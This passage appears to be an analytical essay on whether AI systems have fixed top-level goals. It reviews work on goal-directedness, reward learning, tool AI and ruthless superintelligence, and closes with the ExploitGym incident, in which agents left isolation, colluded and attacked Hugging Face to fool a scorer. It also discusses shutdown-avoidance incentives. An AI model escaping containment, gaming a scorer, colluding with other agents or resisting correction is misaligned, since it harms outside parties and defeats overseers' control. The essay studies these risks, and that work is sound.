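A wrapper built around the user's goal would use every relevant ability to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how close language models come to this. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. In simplified form, their measure is

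GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score possible with the model's abilities − random score).

A GD of 1 means the model fully used its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A weak model can still score 1, because GD compares its performance only with what its own abilities allow.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Measurements were noisy, so a careful builder would measure each block several times. Suppose that towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, and that the model averages 16.5 cm but would average 17.5 cm if it measured as well as it can. Its GD is then 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6.

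To find out how well each model could measure, Everitt and colleagues also asked it to estimate the height of a single block as its only task. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. This looks like Duncan's cases of goal neglect, in which people can state a requirement but don't act on it. The length of the text didn't explain the drop. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its ability.

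Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that how fully a model uses its abilities is a fairly general trait. This trait was also distinct from skill. GPT-4o built a specified tower almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when it had to plan the towers first.

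These results count against the idea that the prompt's goal takes control of the whole model. Some other goal could still be in control, since Everitt and colleagues measured only effort towards the goal they gave. They mention that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. All the models date from early 2025 or before, the tasks used at most five blocks, and the researchers could not test reasoning models systematically because those models often invented the environment's replies. Training on long tasks rewards the care that was missing here, so a newer model might well score higher.

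### Are their choices consistent?

Another way to look for a top-level goal is to ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and check whether its answers fit a single scale. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering*. Their statistical model gives each outcome x an average utility μₓ and some random variation σₓ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

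P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If x is one unit better than y and both have a variation of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that this formula fitted the choices of larger, more capable language models better than those of smaller ones, and that the larger models' preferences ran in circles less often.

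The method has several weaknesses. A model that must choose between two outcomes will appear to have a preference even when it has none. Some models tend to choose whichever option comes first, and averaging over both orders makes that habit look like indifference between the outcomes. A model's answers to a questionnaire may also differ from what it does when it can act. More broadly, Arghal and colleagues, summarising other researchers' work, say that inferring goals from behaviour becomes unreliable when the goal is vague or the agent's picture of the world is wrong.

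Even if the scale is real, it is evidence of consistency, not of Fixity. A model would presumably give one consistent set of answers if told to answer as a miser and another if told to answer as a monk. To support the wrapper claim, researchers would have to show that one scale persists across such prompts and determines what the model does in long tasks.

Failures offer a different kind of evidence. An agent that pursues the wrong goal competently should tend to go wrong in the same way each time, whereas an agent with no stable aim should go wrong in many ways. *The Hot Mess of AI*, by Alexander Hägele and colleagues (January 2026), uses this idea. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the errors into bias, which is the consistent part, and variance, which changes from run to run. Their measure is

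incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16, so its incoherence is 1. If a model alternates between 11 and 17, it has a bias of 4 and a variance of 9, so its incoherence is 9 / (16 + 9) = 0.36.

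Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less coherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, in all the tasks and models they tested. The effect of model size varied, but in several settings the errors of larger, more capable models were less coherent than those of smaller ones.

This is some evidence against a hidden goal that steers long tasks, but it doesn't exclude one. A wrapper-mind with unreliable abilities would also produce scattered errors, and models may reason longest on tasks where they are guessing. The study also concerns average failures, and rare ones may differ. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, which is hard to explain as random error.

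### A scaffold is not a wrapper

A language model alone stops when it has finished its answer. To make it work for hours, developers add a scaffold, software that supplies memory, tools and repeated calls. A simple scaffold runs this loop:

1. Put the task, the notes so far and the latest results into the prompt.
2. Run the model.
3. If the model asks to use a tool, such as a search engine, run the tool and save the result.
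4. If the model says it has finished, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

This outermost loop differs from the one on nostalgebraist's list because it contains no standard for ranking outcomes and doesn't choose which abilities to use. The model makes those decisions. The task is a piece of text, and the user can replace it without changing the loop.

A developer could try to turn a scaffold into a wrapper by writing one permanent task into it and removing every way to change it. This would take very little code, but it would fix only the text. The system would have a fixed top-level goal only if the model reliably chose all its actions according to that text, and the useless keys and the skipped measurements suggest that models don't always do so.

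Recent results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games, show how much a scaffold can matter. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and discover what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses, which is the organisation's word for the software around the model. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. These are some of the scores:

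| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember, not in any top-level goal they give it. The gap in scores therefore shows that memory matters, but not whether a top-level goal does. Good records may not be enough to manage a long task, though, since Shallice and Burgess's patients failed at their errands for reasons other than poor memory.

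The model matters as well. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's score with that same harness, 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over 7.8%.

On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed them. It also invented its own shorthand to record the state of each game and plan its next actions. This is hard to reconcile with a claim that Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, makes in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He writes that when a language model produces a skilful output, 99% of the explanation is that a person would have produced it in similar circumstances. Astra may have learned its reasoning habits by imitating people, but it can't have learned the solutions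 that way, because it had never seen the games.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols and to check its predictions against what happened. Astra had to identify the goal of each game before it could build tools to reach it. This fits the view that general abilities are tools for many subgoals, but it would also fit a system with one permanent goal, winning. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real work.

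### Who chooses the larger aims?

In most uses of these systems, people still choose the larger aims. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI writes that "people still set our research priorities", though the system chooses many of the subgoals along the way.

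The division isn't always clean in practice. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would need a way to choose research questions when nobody has assigned one. Its developers could give it a list of priorities that they revise every month, or a permanent goal.

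## Are subgoal tools safer without a fixed top-level goal?

In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist argued that a permanent goal is far more dangerous than one that can change, because nobody can correct it once the system is running.

He gives the example of a child who loves spaceships at eight. As she learns, her interest may shift to rocket engineering by eighteen, and by thirty she may be a physicist working on something she had never heard of as a child. A wrapper-mind's goal would keep its original terms. Even if the mind came to understand that those terms were as confused as an eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship, it would have no reason to improve them, because it would judge every reason by the same goal. So people couldn't argue it out of a mistake, and learning more would make it better at pursuing that mistake.

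A nearly right goal wouldn't be good enough. If it left out privacy, for example, a powerful optimiser would give up any amount of privacy for a tiny gain in something the goal included. Nostalgebraist thinks people have almost no chance of writing a goal with nothing missing, so he would rather ask how to avoid building a wrapper-mind than how to choose its goal. He hopes that an AGI without a wrapper might, like him, have moral doubts and be open to persuasion. He doesn't claim that such an AGI would be safe, since humans might still lose their place as the dominant species.

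### Changeable goals and correctable goals

A commenter called lc asked which property nostalgebraist hoped to gain by giving up fixed goals. One candidate is corrigibility, which means that a system accepts correction, modification or shutdown by those responsible for it. A system can have a changeable goal without being corrigible. For example, Donald Hobson's paperclip maximiser changes its goal when it sees a walrus in a hat, but it may ignore everything its owner says.

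Hobson used this example to argue that the vast majority of AIs whose inputs can change their goals would not change them by weighing evidence and moral arguments, as humans do. He compared a wrapper-mind to a perfectly symmetrical nuclear bomb, which is easier to analyse than a misshapen one but about as dangerous. A misshapen bomb sometimes fizzles, and an AI that keeps defeating its own purposes might fail too. Charlie Steiner similarly argued that if acceptable goals are so rare that nobody could find one, an AI that is unsure of its goals is no more likely to end up with one.

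Hobson is counting possible designs, but developers don't choose a design at random. He is right, though, that the lack of a wrapper isn't a safety feature in itself. A fraudster could easily use a system that adopted whatever goal it had last heard a good argument for. Safety depends on who can change the goal and whether the system tries to stop them.

A mistaken goal doesn't have to last if the right people can change it. Suppose a system has a harmful goal and its operators have a 50% chance of noticing each month, so that they notice after two months on average. They can then replace the goal if the system is retargetable, but noticing doesn't help with a wrapper-mind, because its goal is fixed. Replacing the goal prevents only later harm, so the advantage is small if the system can do most of its damage before the operators notice.

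Even a temporary goal can give a system a reason to resist correction. A robot making soup won't finish if someone switches it off, so when it searches for ways to get the soup made, it could favour plans that keep the switch out of reach. This reason disappears when the soup is ready, which is an improvement on a permanent goal. But until then, the robot could still cause trouble if it understands the switch and has some way to protect it.

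### Would a mind without a wrapper build one?

Vladimir Nesov expects the danger from AI to begin with AGIs that are not wrapper-minds. He sees the crux as whether such AGIs, if unaligned, will inevitably build or become wrapper-minds. He thinks wrapper-minds are the most efficient way to achieve goals on a very large scale, so an AGI that controlled the future and never built one would waste most of the universe's resources.

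Rob Bensinger argues that agents with shifting goals will stabilise those goals. In Nesov's version, an AGI could instead keep its own flexible character and hand the management of the universe to a machine with a fixed goal. Human safety would then depend on that machine's goal, however open-minded the AGI that built it had been.

Alex Turner doubted that wrapper-minds are the best way to achieve goals, and pointed out that nobody has yet observed a trained system with a single goal that is active in every situation. Nostalgebraist's argument also gives the AGI a reason to hesitate before building a wrapper-mind. If the AGI's values differed even slightly from the goal it wrote down, the new machine would sacrifice whatever that goal left out. An AGI that understood this might prefer a less efficient arrangement that it could still change.

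A commenter called interstice suggested that a civilisation of many human-like AGIs might bargain its way to a joint policy that looked from outside like the pursuit of one goal. Interstice's intuition was that building a wrapper-mind with that goal directly would be riskier, because a small error in the goal could destroy everything of value, whereas a small error in the design of the human-like AGIs might still lead to an acceptable bargain.

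Neither side of this exchange considers a tool that builds a wrapper-mind because someone asks for one. A system that writes excellent software on request could write a program that pursues profit forever, without itself caring about the far future.

### Tool AI and its rivals

Several researchers have proposed ways to use powerful capabilities while people keep control of the goals. The best-known early version came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), he criticised the institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for overlooking the difference between a tool and an agent. An agent calculates which action would most increase some quantity and then takes that action. A tool does the same calculation but shows the user the result, its likely consequences and some alternatives. Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which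 proposes a route to the destination the user chose and lets the user decide whether to follow it.

Yudkowsky replied that a route is unusually easy to check, because drivers care about only a few things, such as time and distance. A plan to cure a disease would have a great many effects, and the tool would have to choose which ones to show. Suppose it predicts 10,000 effects of a new crop and its summary has room for 20. If the crop will poison the groundwater in thirty years, the user needs to see that more than a change in leaf colour. Choosing well requires a model of what people care about, and building one is much of the problem that Karnofsky hoped to avoid.

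Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would also face pressure to become agents. Part of the pressure is economic. If a system needs a second to choose an action and a person needs a minute to review it, a competitor who skips the review can act about sixty times as often. The rest comes from agents' greater ability. Decisions about which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend time on are all actions, and a system that learns to make them well will outperform one that waits for a person to make them.

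Gwern's argument about autonomy is persuasive, and companies now sell AI agents that work for hours. But the argument is for giving systems more freedom to choose means, and none of its steps requires a permanent goal. It still weakens Karnofsky's proposal, which depended on a person deciding whether to act on the plan.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) replaces the single tool with many. In what he calls comprehensive AI services, each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources, and some services develop better ones. People and organisations supply the goals. Drexler argued that people wouldn't need a unified agent with goals of its own to get the benefits of superhuman ability, though he did not claim that nobody would build one.

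A collection of subgoal tools could still pursue something that none of them was built to pursue. Suppose one service writes advertisements, another tests them, and a third moves the budget each night to whichever sold best. Each task lasts a day, but the loop increases sales for as long as it runs, and it may come to favor advertisements that frighten elderly customers because they sell well. The arrangement of the services acts as the selector, and people can change it if someone is watching the whole loop.

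### Rewriting the target inside a network

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search* (2022), John Wentworth considers a network that has learned a general-purpose search procedure with the wrong target. Researchers would supply the goal by editing the network. They would find where it stores the target, find its internal concept of what the user intends, and replace the target with that concept.

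One critic replied that something in the system must already be choosing targets for the search as it runs, and asked whether the researchers would remove that part. Wentworth answered that they would change only the outermost call. The search could still generate subproblems, but all of them would serve the target the researchers had installed. The critic thought this was a plausible design for a learned system, but still expected real systems to be more specialised for their training tasks and to rely less on search.

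This proposal relies on retargetable search, but it would produce something close to a wrapper-mind. Wentworth agreed that fixing the target of a human's search would likewise produce something that pursued that target single-mindedly, quite unlike an ordinary person. Researchers could correct such an AI only if they could edit it again, and a target such as "what the user intends" might or might not lead it to let them. Wentworth also said that choosing the target would remain hard. Nobody can yet retarget a language model's search, as Arghal and colleagues found when they tried to move the goal of their maze-walking model.

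### A system that only answers questions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed the most thorough separation of ability from agency. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would estimate the uncertainty of their outputs. The system would have no goals for the world, and people would supply the questions.

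Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. The threshold would have to be set carefully because small risks add up over many actions. If it were 0.1% and an agent took a million actions with a 0.05% risk each, the software would allow all of them, and about 500 would be expected to cause serious harm.

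The guardrail works only if the system's predictions are accurate, and they are likely to be least accurate for plans unlike anything in its data. A user could also turn the question-answerer into a planner by asking which of a thousand plans would be most likely to make them president. Gwern's point about experiments applies especially to science, because a system that can't choose what to test will learn more slowly than one that can.

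Steven Byrnes raised a practical objection to a similar proposal, that engineers test an agent's plans inside its own world model before letting it act. He imagined a world model with ten million unlabelled parts and a billion connections. A plan would be a list of a few thousand of those parts, and nobody would know what it meant. He also estimated that a person consults and revises their own world model about five times a second. Having people check every step would slow an AI working at that speed by many orders of magnitude.

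### Is the danger in the plan?

In all of these proposals, people supply the goal or the question. In discussions in 2021 with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, Yudkowsky argued that this removes less of the danger than it seems to. Ngo had explored whether an AI could work out hypothetically how to achieve a goal without having that goal. Yudkowsky thought the dangerous part was the search for actions that lead to a particular outcome. A plan has the same effects whether the system that found it wanted the outcome or was only answering a question.

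The planning function Plan(M, s, G) has no input for who supplied the goal G. If G is "no one has cancer in ten years" and the model includes a way to kill everyone, a plan to do so scores perfectly, whether G comes from a wrapper-mind that wants to end cancer or from a hospital that consults the planner once.

The source of the goal still affects what happens around the plan. A planner that someone consults once has no reason to hide its output or prevent a second request. A person can read the plan and refuse to carry it out, but that helps only if they can tell that it is dangerous. They can tell with a route across town, but with a plan to build a new kind of microscopic machine, they may have to rely on the system's description of what it would do.

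How dangerous a plan is also depends on the task. Most of the easiest ways to get a carton of milk are harmless. Yudkowsky was thinking of tasks so ambitious that any successful plan would have to be extremely powerful. His argument is weaker for a system that respects limits on side effects, such as the limits Wentworth and Lorell hope instrumental goals will include. But somebody would have to show that those limits hold for such ambitious tasks.

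### Byrnes's case for ruthlessness

Byrnes (2026) gives a more recent version of the argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. By a ruthless sociopath he means a system that will lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its aims, and that doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. He agrees that this is a strange and specific thing to expect, and argues for it as follows:

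1. An AI that could found and run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences, would not be choosing its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds actions that work.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. The AI may use consequentialist reasoning to get outcomes it wants, or it may imitate people who already know what to do.
3. Consequentialist search is ruthless by default, because it looks for whatever maximises its objective. An objective such as "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".
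4. Imitation of people isn't ruthless by default, because most people aren't. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities this way.
5. Imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. Superintelligence will therefore need consequentialism, either in a modified language model or in some new kind of AI.

Humans are consequentialists too, but Byrnes thinks that evolved social instincts restrain them and that nobody yet knows how to give an AI anything equivalent.

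Byrnes supports the fifth step with a thought experiment. Engineers seal millions of language models in a box with a simulated world and open it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans starting from the Stone Age invented science and industry with no outside help. For the models to do the same, something in the box would have to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, he argues, errors would pile up. If they kept what worked, consequentialism would gradually replace what they had learned from people.

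One commenter objected that a perfect imitation of people would include their ability to invent things. The commenter imagined competent adults in the box who could remember only the past hour. By keeping obsessive notes, they might still make endless discoveries, and their social instincts would restrain them. The commenter suggested that a language model could perhaps learn that whole process by imitation. Byrnes replied that models are good at imitating a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not how the person changes in between, at least not in a form that carries over to a new subject. The commenter also noted that reinforcement learning is a growing share of language models' training, and argued that this should make Byrnes less sure that their abilities come from imitation.

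Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on a fixed top-level goal. A search can be ruthless about a goal typed in a minute ago. Byrnes says he is happy to have ruthless AIs play chess and design chips. This is acceptable because the search considers only a small range of options. If he is right, removing the wrapper from a powerful consequentialist would limit how long it ruthlessly pursued any one goal, but would not make the system kinder.

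The third step may be hasty, however. Byrnes cites researchers' experience with the reinforcement learning systems and planners they built in the 2010s, which did exploit gaps in their objectives. But those systems had no model of people, so they couldn't have interpreted an objective as its author meant it. A system could still search for plans while considering only those a decent person would consider. Whether anyone can build such a restriction so that it survives heavy optimisation is an open question, and Byrnes claims that nobody knows how.

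### When a means becomes an end

Training can also turn a subgoal into something a system pursues for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses how this happens when an AI learns its reward function from people's choices. Suppose Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she likes vegetables will cook more of them, when she wants a healthier ice cream.

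A common way to learn rewards has this flaw. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes they prefer the clip in which more good things happen. But people also prefer clips that end in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people judge this way and the clips are one step long, the method learns each state's long-run value instead of its reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

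Even a slight mixture of instrumental and terminal goals can be disastrous. The paper's example has three states. An agent starts in a common state, where it usually waits a long time before it can leave for an instrumental goal, which is mildly unpleasant. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the terminal goal, which is worth a lot, and then return to the common state.

In this example, the wait lasts 98 steps on average and the terminal goal is worth 100. The last column below is 97% true reward and 3% long-run value, measured relative to the common state.

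| State | True reward | Long-run value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.0 | 1.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

A full cycle takes 100 steps and earns 99 points by the true reward, or 0.99 per step. It earns about 1.02 per step by the mixed reward, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.9 per step by that measure. An agent that maximises the mixed reward will therefore stay at the instrumental goal, which earns −1 per step by the true reward, the lowest rate any policy can get.

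Marklund and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. An AI that had learned to value the short successes might keep the patient repeating them indefinitely, since a cured patient would stop coming and earn it no more reward.

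In their most surprising case, people want the AI to shut down. If it learns to value the steps that lead to shutdown, it has a reason to stay on so it can keep taking them.

Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem about slight mixtures only for the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of a mixture to be too strict for real systems. The result is still relevant to the hope that systems made only of subgoals would be safer. An agent that gets cocoa for a cake has reason to stop when it has enough and to avoid wrecking the kitchen, because it still has to bake the cake. An agent that values getting cocoa for its own sake has neither reason. It can go wrong this way without a wrapper if the reward lasts long enough to be worth collecting. People who can change the reward can fix the problem when they see it, but Marklund and colleagues point out that the repaired system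 may start valuing another means for its own sake.

### Seven hundred agents and a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

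The main motive for the attack seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which drew on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, found that many agents already had the hidden data because they had worked out how the test generated it. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it and reject any answer obtained by cheating. Fortune (2026) had instead reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Greenblatt (2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that some agents gave other reasons, such as finding solutions to specific tasks or obtaining credentials for the group.

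The agents were wrong about the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the test never checked how an agent had found the data, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

The case shows that a bounded task doesn't limit the harm an agent may do in pursuing it. Each agent had a small, well-defined target, and nobody had asked it to attack another company. But the task didn't effectively limit the methods agents could use, and nothing made them stop when a task turned out to be impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and for asking for help or stopping.

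The agents' reasoning also shows that many of them knew they were going beyond their task. METR found that they joined anyway because they thought the research would be useful to the group and because they were inclined to help their peers. One agent reasoned that it should not harm an outside company's systems and paused, but after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it continued as if it had received permission. Other agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

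It is much harder to infer what top-level goal the agents had, if any. A wrapper-mind that wanted only a high score for itself would not normally risk failing its own task, yet some agents did so in experiments that helped the rest. Such a mind could still have volunteered if it believed it had little to lose, and recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and told some that they had already lost any chance of a score. A fixed goal of high scores for the whole group would explain the sacrifices better, but it would not explain why some agents refused, unless they judged the situation differently.

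An explanation without a fixed goal fits at least as well. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials for the group. These are useful for almost any goal, so a system can pursue them for a temporary purpose as easily as for a permanent one. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The agents may therefore have been following a habit as well as goals they took from one another.

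METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. That drop would be expected if the surrounding text does much to determine which goals a model pursues, but a wrapper-mind that behaved well whenever it seemed to be dealing with the public could also produce it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the instructions the same and vary only the signs that someone is watching.
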